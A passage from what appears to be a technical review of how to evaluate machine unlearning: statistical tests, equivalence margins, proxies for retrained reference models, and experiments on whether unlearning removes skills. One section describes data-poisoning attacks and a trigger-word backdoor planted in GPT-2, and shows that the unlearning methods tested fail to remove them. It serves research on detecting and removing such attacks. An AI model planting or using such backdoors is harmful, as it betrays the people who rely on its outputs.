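The data check covers the minimum gap described above, whether the original and reference models have similar accuracy on R, and duplicates. One of their benchmarks had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the options reordered. A random split would have put copies of about half the forget questions into the retain set. When they moved the options in the forget questions to new positions, the gap also shrank from 18–21 points to 5–11 for two of their three model families.

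To check the grader, Khan and colleagues also graded replies against a deliberately wrong option, which should give a much lower score than the right one. One lenient rule accepted any reply that contained the correct letter. When the prompt did not list the options, this rule gave a model 87% for the correct letters and 84% for wrong ones. On properly trained models, it reduced a real gap of 18 points to 4 on one benchmark and to −1 on the other. A grader that accepts any reply containing "Friday" would have the same fault, since a model working through the weekday problem may mention every day of the week.

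*OpenUnlearning* tests evaluation metrics on models that are known to have or lack the target knowledge. The developer can do the same with the models trained on D and on R during task selection, and drop any score that doesn't separate the two groups.

Khan and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into the training code to see whether they would be noticeable. Correct training raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on other questions. Training for a single pass over the data reduced that advantage to 2 points, and calculating the loss on the questions as well as the answers reduced it to −4. Neither run produced an error message. If the original model's training had a fault like this, a developer might conclude that the model had learned nothing from the traces. If only the reference's training had the fault, the reference would score too low, and a model that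 had unlearned the traces perfectly would appear to have kept the skill.

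## How many test questions and training runs are needed?

Model B scored 42% on the new problems, and the retrained reference scored 41%. With different problems of the same kind or another training run, the difference might have been five points instead of one. Before calling these scores a match, an evaluator needs to know how much they could vary by chance.

### Four sources of chance

| Source | What changes on a repeat | What reduces its effect |
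|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | The evaluator draws other problems of the same kind | More questions |
| Sampling of answers | The model gives another answer to the same question | Several answers per question |
| Training seed | Training starts from other weights and takes the examples in another order | More training runs |
| Unlearning seed | The unlearning method takes the examples in another order | More unlearning runs |

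Both seeds matter because, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, the definition of unlearning compares two distributions of models. A single retrained reference is one draw from its distribution. If that run scored unusually low on the skill, a perfect unlearning method would appear to have left some of the skill behind.

On a small test, random variation from answer sampling alone can hide a real difference in accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the evaluation seed. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy ranged from 5 to 15 points. It was especially high on small tests, where one more correct answer raises the score by about three points.

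Collecting several answers to each question reduces the variance of the score, but only to a limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce variance, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make the score depend more on which questions the evaluator chose.

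### Why a missing difference is not a match

Suppose the evaluator gives Model A, which kept about three quarters of the skill, only 50 new problems. It solves 28 and the reference solves 20. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.1, meaning two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only because the test was too small. An evaluator who took the result as a match would pass a model that had kept most of the skill.

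TOFU's forget quality, the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, has the same weakness. Maini and colleagues read a high value as "strong forgetting". TOFU's forget sets contain 40, 200 or 400 questions. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with 40 questions and below 0.001 with 200, so the same gap would pass on the smallest forget set and fail on the next one. The test also assumes that the questions are independent, but the smallest set covers only two authors, with 20 questions about each.

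Later papers interpret the p-value the same way. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any p-value above 0.05 as successful unlearning. According to *GUARD* (2025), a higher value "supports the null hypothesis" that the distributions are identical, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) takes a high value to mean that the unlearned model mimics the retrained one. All three treat a failure to detect a difference as evidence that the models match.

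Low p-values are more informative. TOFU's four baseline methods stayed below 0.05 even with 40 questions, so the test could distinguish their models from the reference model. But the test used only one reference model, and another retrained model might also differ from it. A 2023 unlearning challenge at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called for more than 500 copies of the model, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for large language models.

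The same mistake is easy to make when checking for damage. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to existing unlearning methods that pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set text away from those of retained text. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a model unlearned with this term scored 41.5%, and one unlearned without it scored 45.1%. This 3.7-point fall is 0.67 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. None of the differences they report with a standard error exceeded 1.2 standard errors, and they interpret the results as showing that capability was "preserved".

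The intervals below, calculated from their figures, show how much the strength of that evidence varies.

| Benchmark | Change in points | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −3.7 | −12.7 to 5.3 |
| MBPP | −0.6 | −5.8 to 4.6 |
| MMLU | +0.3 | −0.6 to 1.3 |

The MMLU result is good evidence that general knowledge barely changed, but the HumanEval result is compatible with a loss of 12 points. Tang and Khanna report the decline and note that it was much smaller on MBPP, which has three times as many problems. Both models had undergone unlearning, so the comparison could not have shown a match with retraining in any case.

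### Setting a margin in advance

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator assumes that the models differ by an amount that matters and calls them a match only if the data rule out a difference that large. Drug regulators use this approach to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference. For the copied traces, one fifth of the induced gap of 21 points gives a margin of 4.2 points either way. The fraction depends on how much leftover skill the parties will tolerate, so statistics can't determine it. The evaluator has to choose it before seeing the results, because afterward they could always pick a margin wide enough to pass.

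The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the unlearned model's score and the reference's score. The scores count as matching only if the whole interval lies between −4.2 and 4.2 points. Each end of a 90% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so a model whose true difference is exactly 4.2 points would pass at most about 5% of the time. If the whole interval lies outside the margin, the models differ by an amount that matters. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the test is inconclusive.

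Suppose each model answers its own set of 500 questions. For Model B,

standard error = √(0.42 × 0.58 / 500 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 5.1 points, either way. It therefore runs from −4.1 to 6.1, and the test is inconclusive. Equal scores would not have helped, because an interval from −5.1 to 5.1 also crosses the margin. The evaluator could have worked out beforehand that this test had no chance of showing a match.

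With about 740 questions per model, the interval would just fit if the measured scores were equal. The evaluator needs about 2,350 for an 80% chance of passing when the models really are equally good. Miller's calculation suggests that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, but it is for the more common task of detecting a difference. Under favourable assumptions, 1,000 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time.

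### Using the same questions for both models

The evaluator needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones and the analysis uses the difference on each. Questions that both models solve or both fail then add almost nothing to the error. Model B's results differed from the reference's on 11 problems in 100, and those of Model E, which has the same average score, differed on 45. The table applies these rates to 500 shared questions.

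| Comparison with the reference | Standard error | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, separate questions | 3.1 | −4.1 to 6.1 | Inconclusive |
| Model B, shared questions | 1.5 | −1.4 to 3.4 | Match |
| Model E, shared questions | 3.0 | −3.9 to 5.9 | Inconclusive |

Sharing questions hardly helps with Model E because it and the reference solve such different problems.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Questions from a single template aren't, because a model that can't handle the template will probably fail most of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping, and found that on one reading test they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

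Suppose the 500 questions come from 50 templates, ten from each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and Model B's standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points. Its interval widens to −3.1 to 5.1 and no longer fits. Writing new templates would fix this with far fewer added questions than generating more versions of the existing ones.

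### When more questions stop helping

The intervals so far treat both models as fixed, as Miller's formulas do. This is reasonable for comparing two finished models, but comparing an unlearning method with retraining also requires accounting for how much results vary between training runs.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) provide the best measurements of this spread for pretraining in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The standard deviation of the final scores was 1.75 points on HumanEval, 0.87 on the science questions of ARC-C and 0.49 on MMLU. On GSM8K it was 0.52, but the models solved only 4.1% of the problems, so their scores had little room to vary. A real retraining run would usually also change the order of the examples,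 which might increase the spread.

Fine-tuning runs can differ much more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the drop may have come from formatting. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, over five fine-tuning seeds on one language task.

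The unlearning seed may matter less. Tang and Khanna ran one method with three seeds on the same original model, and its overall score stayed between 0.688 and 0.692 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result doesn't show how the method would perform on a model from another training run.

If both models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference is roughly

q²/n + s²_ref/m_ref + s²_unl/m_unl.

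Here q is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question, n is the number of questions, s is the standard deviation between runs and m is the number of runs. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. The s terms exclude scatter on individual questions. That scatter would average out on a longer test, and it probably accounts for part of the spread that Madaan and colleagues measured on small tests.

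The next table shows how far the 90% interval extends in each direction, using Model B's value of q (about 33 points) and assuming that s is 2 points for both the reference and the unlearned model. Model B scored one point above the reference, so it matches the reference only if the interval extends less than 3.2 points each way.

| Runs of each kind | 500 questions | 5,000 questions | Unlimited questions |
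|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

No number of questions is enough to show a match with one run of each kind, but 500 questions are enough with ten runs of each. The table slightly overstates the uncertainty by holding q constant, since averaging over more runs would remove some of the disagreements on single questions. It also understates the uncertainty by treating s as known. With four runs of each kind, an evaluator who has to estimate s should multiply the standard error by about 1.94 instead of 1.645.

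If s were 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, it would take about 19 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing a match, even with unlimited questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, but they didn't have the resources for either. Their standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

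If a developer has to submit one particular model, more unlearning runs would show how the method usually performs but would not change that model. The evaluator can compare it with the average of several references, but an honestly retrained model may also be some way from that average. About 4% of retrained models would be more than 4.2 points away if s is 2 points, and about a third would be if s is 4.4.

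*Erased, but Not Gone* addresses this by using the spread of retrained models as the standard. It trained ten image classifiers without the forgotten class and repeatedly resampled them to form reference intervals for six measures of internal similarity. It then checked another retrained model, which passed on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, where it fell outside about 18% of the resampled intervals. The paper counts a result outside the intervals as evidence of a mismatch, but does not count a result inside them as proof of forgetting.

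### Small gaps and several skills

The smaller the induced gap, the more test questions the evaluator needs. If the traces had added 5 points instead of 21, a margin of one fifth of the gap would be 1 point. With separate questions for each model, the evaluator would then need over 13,000 questions, instead of about 740, for an interval centered on zero to fit within the margin. The residual share would also be nearly useless with 500 questions per model, because the 90% interval for the 5-point gap would include zero.

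Even a gap of 21 points has a 90% interval from about 16 to 26 with separate sets of 500 questions, so one fifth of it could be anything from 3.2 to 5.2 points. The simplest solution is to set the margin in points using the gap from the selection stage, then leave it alone. Alternatively, the evaluator can test directly whether

(unlearned − reference) − 0.2 × (original − reference)

is below zero. If the gap is clearly positive, this shows that the residual share is below one fifth without any division, and its standard error takes account of the uncertainty in the gap. A second test, with a plus sign in place of the middle minus and a result above zero, rules out the same amount of over-forgetting.

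Testing many skills raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose unlearning has worked perfectly and the evaluator tests for a significant difference on ten independent skills at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Using a threshold of 0.5% for each skill lowers that chance to about 5%.

If the evaluator instead wants to claim that the model matches the reference on all ten skills, every equivalence test has to pass. The tests don't need a stricter threshold, because a single real mismatch will usually block the claim. But a model that matches the reference perfectly and has an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs a pass rate of nearly 98%, which takes more questions and runs. An evaluator with a limited budget will often learn more by testing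 two or three skills thoroughly than ten superficially, provided they choose the skills before seeing the unlearned model's scores.

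## What can stand in for a retrained model?

A convincing match may take ten retrained references, but many developers can't train even one.

Compute is the usual obstacle to retraining. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with ten times as many of each would need about 1.6 million GPU-hours, or more than 500 days on the same cluster.

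Even with enough money, a developer can't retrain the model if it has lost the training code, no longer holds some of the data, or never recorded which documents it used. Some forget sets also have no proven connection to the training data. Yoon and colleagues point out that unlearning on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, isn't defined as deleting a specific part of the training data. If a model never trained on any of the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning, R is the same as D, and the original model is its own retrained reference. The formal definition then leaves nothing to unlearn, even if the model knows a lot about viruses.

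### Is a standard useless if nobody can compute it?

If nobody can train the reference model, a developer facing a deletion request cannot check whether its own model matches it. Critics of the retraining standard therefore prefer a criterion that developers can test, such as whether the model no longer reveals the content under an agreed evaluation.

Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be right even if it is hard to reach. Replacing it with an easier one hides what the developer is promising. A paper without a retrained reference should either state and justify a proxy or make a narrower claim, for instance that the model does not disclose the content.

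This is a good defence of the definition. Medical researchers can't observe how a treated patient would have done without the drug either, so they estimate it from a control group. But the estimate is only as good as the control group. Yoon and colleagues list three possible proxies and ask authors to explain what each one approximates, without discussing how each might mislead.

Ideally, a proxy would differ from the original model in F and in nothing else.

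### Repeating one stage, or going back to a checkpoint

Suppose the developer pretrained its model, trained it on the copied traces, and then trained it further on other mathematics and on conversations. If it saved the model just before the traces, it can restart from there and repeat the later training without F. This keeps the pretrained weights, the remaining data and the training settings the same.

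If F appears nowhere in the earlier data, the result is a proper retrained reference. The main risk is that pretraining included copies or rewordings of F, which, like any traces left in R, would make the reference's score too high and the induced gap too small. To check for this, the developer can search the pretraining data and test whether the saved model gives the traces a much higher probability than new solutions of the same kind.

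A cheaper option is to use the saved model, or checkpoint, as the reference without any further training. This model lacks F, but it also lacks everything that came after F. Write E for the early data, L for the later data in R, and s( ) for the average score after training on the listed data in order. Then

s(E, F, L) − s(E) = [s(E, F, L) − s(E, L)] + [s(E, L) − s(E)].

The first bracket is the induced gap, and the second is the effect of later training on R. In the running example, the original model scored 62% on new problems that need a cycle, and the retrained reference scored 41%. If the checkpoint scores 30%, the apparent gap is 32 points, with 21 from F and 11 from later training. Model B matched the reference with a score of 42%, but with the checkpoint as the baseline it would seem to have kept (42 − 30) / 32, or about 38%, of what the original model learned from F.

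The checkpoint usually makes the gap too large, because later training tends to improve a model. It can also make the gap too small. If the later data were mostly conversations, they might have weakened the model's mathematics, and the checkpoint would then score above the true reference.

Control tasks help reveal the problem. The original model scored 70% on problems that don't need a cycle. If the checkpoint scores only 57% on them, later training probably explains much of the difference on the main test too. But subtracting 13 points from the apparent gap would be too simple, because later training may have helped one kind of problem more than the other.

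O'Brien and colleagues have released models that would allow a direct measurement. The models' training ended with "annealing", a stage of 50 billion tokens that included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction-following data and 11.5 billion from academic papers. One pair consists of a checkpoint from before annealing and the finished model, with the same filter applied throughout. The difference between their scores is the second bracket in the formula.

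### Retraining a smaller model

A developer that can't retrain its full model can train two small ones, one on D and one on R, changing only the scale and not the data or the method. The small model trained on R is too weak to serve as the reference itself, so the developer subtracts the difference between the small models' scores from the large original model's score.

There is good evidence that small models can show which data helps with which task. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten different training sets and compared their losses, a measure of prediction error, on six tests. The training sets that gave lower losses were mostly the same for the largest models as for models with 57 million parameters, which were trained with 175 times less compute. With 370 times less compute, the match was weaker on two tests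 of question answering. Losses were often informative even where a small model's accuracy was no better than guessing, so an evaluator should record the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy.

Small and large models can agree on how training sets rank but differ on the size of the gap between them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without medical text. The gap in predicting medical articles grew with scale. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest filtered model did only as well on these articles as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the difference in compute was about 30 times. They also tested smaller models on medical exam questions, but even the unfiltered ones were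 too weak for the scores to show whether filtering had worked.

A pair of small models is therefore likely to underestimate the gap. If it shows a gap of 10 points instead of 21, the estimated reference score is 52%, and Model B's score of 42%, which is about right, looks like severe over-forgetting. Training model pairs at three or four sizes would show whether the gap is still growing. However, both papers changed large parts of the training data, and changing only a few thousand traces might have a different effect.

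### Training on filtered data

Developers sometimes already have models trained on data that was filtered for safety reasons. Such a model can have the same size, architecture and number of training tokens as the original. But a filter chooses documents by topic or wording, while F is a fixed list. A filter that removes more than F makes the reference too weak and the gap too large, and one that misses part of F does the opposite. A filter designed to catch every document on a topic targets S-full, all the training examples of a behaviour, rather than F.

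O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms by having a language model extract them from the biology papers supplied with WMDP. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. Their milder filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those labeled harmless. It removed only 4.96% of annealing documents.

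The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. The hazard questions come from WMDP's biology section, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. In the version without options, the prompt does not list the four possible answers, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives them. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazard questions | Hazard questions without options | MMLU | LAMBADA |
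|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 48.9 |

Filtering lowered the hazard scores by 6 to 9 points when questions came with answer options and by 10 to 12 points when they didn't. In the latter case, the filtered models were close to guessing. Oddly, one filtered model's score rose by 7 points on LAMBADA, which has nothing to do with biology, but a follow-up suggests that this matters little. O'Brien and colleagues gave that model and the unfiltered one the same further training on multiple-choice questions, so that neither would be less familiar with the format. The gap on hazard questions hardly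 changed, going from 9.7 points to 9.8. The gap on LAMBADA, which was only 2.2 points in this evaluation before the extra training, fell to 0.2.

It is less clear what the gap measures. In a test set where about a third of the documents were hazardous, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but just 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The hazardous share of flagged documents is probably much lower on ordinary web pages. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". When the pipeline removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed alone. If F were just the hazardous papers, these filtered models would make poor references, because they have also missed a lot of ordinary biology.

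The filtered models would be much better references if the forget set were exactly the documents that a filter removed. Even then the match would be imperfect, because they were trained on some documents more than once to reach the same number of tokens.

### Where the filter draws the line

Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia to compare a narrow and a wide data filter. Each article had a single topic label. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, while the wide one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They trained all models for the same number of steps.

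Both filters made the model worse at predicting articles on biology and the neighbouring sciences, and the wide filter had the larger effect. On culture, geography and history, both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one, because they had spent more of their training on those subjects. When the researchers later trained the filtered models on biology, the narrowly filtered one took 325 steps to catch up with the unfiltered model and the widely filtered one took 350.

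If F is the list of biology articles, the narrowly filtered model is the right reference. It learned some biology from articles about diseases, but those articles are in R, so it is supposed to have that knowledge. If the aim is to remove biology as a subject, the same knowledge means the filter failed.

The choice of reference model can reverse the verdict on an unlearning method. Shilov and colleagues also tested their own method, which confines biology to certain weights during training and then sets those weights to zero. The resulting model predicted biology articles less well than either filtered model. They count this as stronger removal, but it is over-forgetting if the narrowly filtered model is the reference.

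A filter meant to remove the copied traces might remove all number theory. A model trained on the remaining data would probably score below the true reference, since R includes other number theory. Before relying on such a model, the developer should have people read samples of what the filter removed and kept, and include problems from neighbouring topics among the controls.

### Using proxies with opposite biases

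The next table gives each proxy an invented score that reflects its most likely fault. The last three columns show the residual share each proxy would give for the three unlearned models, which scored 57%, 42% and 25%.

| Reference | Score | Gap | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without F | 41 | 21 | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.76 |
| Repeated stage, with copies of F in pretraining | 47 | 15 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.47 |
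| Checkpoint before F | 30 | 32 | 0.84 | 0.38 | −0.16 |
| Estimate from smaller models | 52 | 10 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −2.70 |
| Trained without any number theory | 33 | 29 | 0.83 | 0.31 | −0.28 |

A developer without the first row could still conclude that Model A kept some of the skill, because it scores above the highest proxy, and that Model C lost too much, because it scores below the lowest. Model B scores between the proxies, so the developer couldn't tell from them whether it matches the reference.

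This works only if the true reference lies between the proxies. If the developer had used only the checkpoint and the filtered model, a perfectly unlearned model would have scored above both. So at least one proxy should have a bias that probably raises its score.

### Tests that need no retrained model

Some researchers try to avoid using a retrained reference model. *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that examples a model trained on together have all shaped the same weights. The model's internal activations for those examples should therefore be more statistically dependent on one another than its activations for unseen examples are.

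The test takes a sample from F, splits it at random into halves of n examples each, and records the activations. It then calculates the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion,

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K contains the similarities between the activations within one half, L contains those within the other, and H centres the values. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A result near zero indicates independence. The evaluator repeats the calculation with the examples in different orders for F, for examples known to be in R, and for examples the model has never seen. F passes if its results are closer to those for the unseen examples than to those for the examples in R.

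In an experiment on an image classifier, F was a random tenth of the training images. The test classed 87% of samples from F as unseen for retrained models, compared with 84% for a method that retrains on random labels, 52% for SalUn and 3% for Unroll. A membership attack had about the same success rate on all four, so the test detected a difference that the attack missed. The test would probably also detect a filter placed in front of an unchanged model, since the model's activations would be the same as before.

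But the test checks only whether F's own examples look like training data, so, as with a membership test, a model can pass it and still have the skill. None of the models was trained on the weekday problems, so applying the test to those wouldn't show which models have the skill. The experiments on classifiers didn't test skill removal either. F was a random sample of the training images, so models could learn from R nearly everything they could learn from F, and the retrained models still labelled 93% of F's images correctly. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that general damage to a model may look like unlearning.

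*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the original model in place of a retrained one. Its method trains the model to respond to F's examples as the original responds to held-out examples. The paper notes that the original still carries F's influence, so the method uses it only on inputs outside F. This may be reasonable for making F's examples look unseen, but the original can't be the reference for a skill. The original's 62% on new problems already reflects what it learned from the traces, so a model that had kept the entire skill would match the reference perfectly.

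As with the backdoor, an evaluator does not need a retrained model if they already know what it would score. If the traces had taught an invented notation that appears nowhere in R, a retrained model would score at chance.

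## What have experiments found about skills after unlearning?

To show whether unlearning removed a skill, an experiment needs a known forget set that the model trained on, test prompts from outside that set, and a retrained model for comparison. Most published experiments lack at least one of these. Work on poisoned data comes closest to having all three, because the experimenters add the forget set to the training data themselves.

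### Poisoned examples

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods using a complete list of the poisoned examples in a model's training data, then checked whether the effects of the poison disappeared. Because the list was complete, retraining was certain to remove those effects, which it isn't when some of the poison remains in R.

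The experimenters used three kinds of attack. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on everything. The attacker works out the weights of a bad model, then alters some training images so that training tends to settle near those weights. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen test image without lowering its general accuracy. The counterpart for text is a backdoor. They flipped the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney", then tested the model on 58 new reviews containing it. Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to training examples. This barely affects the model's answers but leaves a faint mark that the experimenters can look for later.

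Pawelczyk and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on 25,000 film reviews. In most experiments they poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. They allowed each unlearning method up to a tenth of the original training compute, which they consider generous because a tenth of the compute used to train a large model is still a lot.

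The table below gives accuracy on ordinary test images after an indiscriminate attack. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on R and to differ from it on F.

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.7 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Retrained reference | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Further training on R | 87.7 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
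| SCRUB | 85.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Further training of the last three layers on R | 71.2 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Last three layers retrained from scratch on R | 49.9 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

This experiment meets all three conditions. Training the whole model further on R recovered between 80% and 87% of the accuracy lost to the poison. The last three methods in the table did worse than leaving the poisoned model alone, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to chance among ten classes. By Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, SCRUB recovered half of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and about three quarters with 1,250, although they write that it completely fails against this attack.

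The figures are averages over eight runs, and the table omits the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell whether a shortfall of 1.5 points is more than normal variation. The reference may also be slightly too weak, because its score rises from 87.0% with two passes over the data to 89.2% with ten, and retrained classifiers elsewhere in the paper reach about 90%.

Further training on R after targeted attacks preserved general accuracy but did little or nothing to correct the misclassified image. Gradient ascent partly removed the effect but lowered general accuracy by well over ten points. A developer who tested only general accuracy would have thought further training was a fairly good unlearning method. However, the attack fooled the classifier on only about 29 of 100 randomly chosen target images. The other images can't be used to test unlearning because the poison had no effect on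 them.

No method removed the backdoor from GPT-2 either. After the researchers retrained the last three layers from scratch, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary reviews was 0%. They suspect this method badly damaged GPT-2's ability to generate text. A model that gets every ordinary review wrong will presumably also get the Disney reviews wrong, so the 100% success rate does not show that the trigger survived.

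Yoon and colleagues cite these experiments as a particularly informative kind of test, because they examine what the forget set did to the model's behaviour. This is true of the indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, but the Gaussian test is closer to a membership test. For each poisoned example, the evaluator takes the noise ξ that was added to it and calculates

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where g is the direction in which changing the clean example would raise the model's loss fastest, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on the noise, I averages zero. In one classifier the average was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 away after further training on R with random noise added to each step, so about two thirds of the mark remained. The mark is faint to begin with. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise, the test flagged only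 2.8% of the noise that the classifier had trained on.

The Gaussian test revealed a weakness in ordinary membership tests. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to pass a standard membership test, but at low false-positive rates that test could hardly identify the forget set even before unlearning, so passing it was weak evidence that unlearning had worked.

### Why the poison stays

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples may shift a model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so reversing the shift takes more steps than the budget allows. They may also shift the weights in a direction unrelated to what clean data teaches, so further training on clean data would never reverse the shift.

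They tested both ideas on simple models that have a single best set of weights, so they could calculate exactly how unlearning should change those weights. In a logistic regression on image features, removing 384 poisoned images required a much larger change than removing 384 random ones. In a linear regression on artificial data, updates from clean examples were nearly at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison.

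The second explanation fits the indiscriminate results poorly. The linear regression used an indiscriminate attack, yet in the image classifier, further training on clean images worked best against that kind of attack. Perhaps a large network can regain its accuracy without its weights returning to where they would have been without the attack. The researchers did not test either explanation on the full networks.

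The explanation is also doubtful for useful skills. Training on a copied solution to a mathematics problem probably shifts the weights in much the same direction as training on other mathematics. Further training on R might then fail for a different reason, because it gives the model more practice in the skill it should be losing.

### Newer methods against poison

Both models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and newer unlearning methods exist. But the later studies use different attacks, so they do not show whether the newer methods would have done better against the attacks used here.

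*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning in image classifiers, includes retrained models and finds that unlearning's success against poisoned data varies greatly with the type of attack and its settings. Its backdoor test also shows why zero is the wrong target for the attack's success rate. The retrained model still assigned about 10% of the test images carrying the trigger to the attacker's class, because 10% of the images belonged there.

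The *REM* method of Schoepf and colleagues, which uses disposable neurons, can work even when the developer has identified only some of the poisoned images. In one run with half of them identified, the share of poisoned images that received the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, the level of chance, within five passes over the data. But the researchers measured this on the poisoned training images, and an evaluator would also want to check that the trigger fails on new images.

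For models that summarise text, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to roughly 1,000 poisoned examples detected in an earlier step. It takes at most 50 steps, at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate, and restores an earlier version of the model if the score on 500 clean summaries falls below 95% of the original. Summary quality fell by less than 0.006 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. These limits probably prevent the collapse that gradient ascent caused in Pawelczyk and colleagues' classifiers. However, the stopping rule measures only damage to the model, so it could end unlearning while the attack still works.

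### Removing programming or mathematics

Other researchers have tried to remove a whole skill that a language model learned during general training. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) used MBPP's training questions to represent programming and GSM8K's to represent school mathematics. After the paper's stronger method was used to remove both skills from Llama-3-70B, the model's score fell from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP's test questions and from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K's. Its MMLU score barely changed (64.9% to 64.8%).

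This method is a filter. It runs the training questions through the model, records the internal activations at the end of each question, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each activation. These define a box around the activations typical of the skill. When the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the system stops and outputs "Your query is not valid." In Llama-3-8B, a box for mathematics that extended between 15 and 20 standard deviations either side of the mean contained nearly all of the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones.

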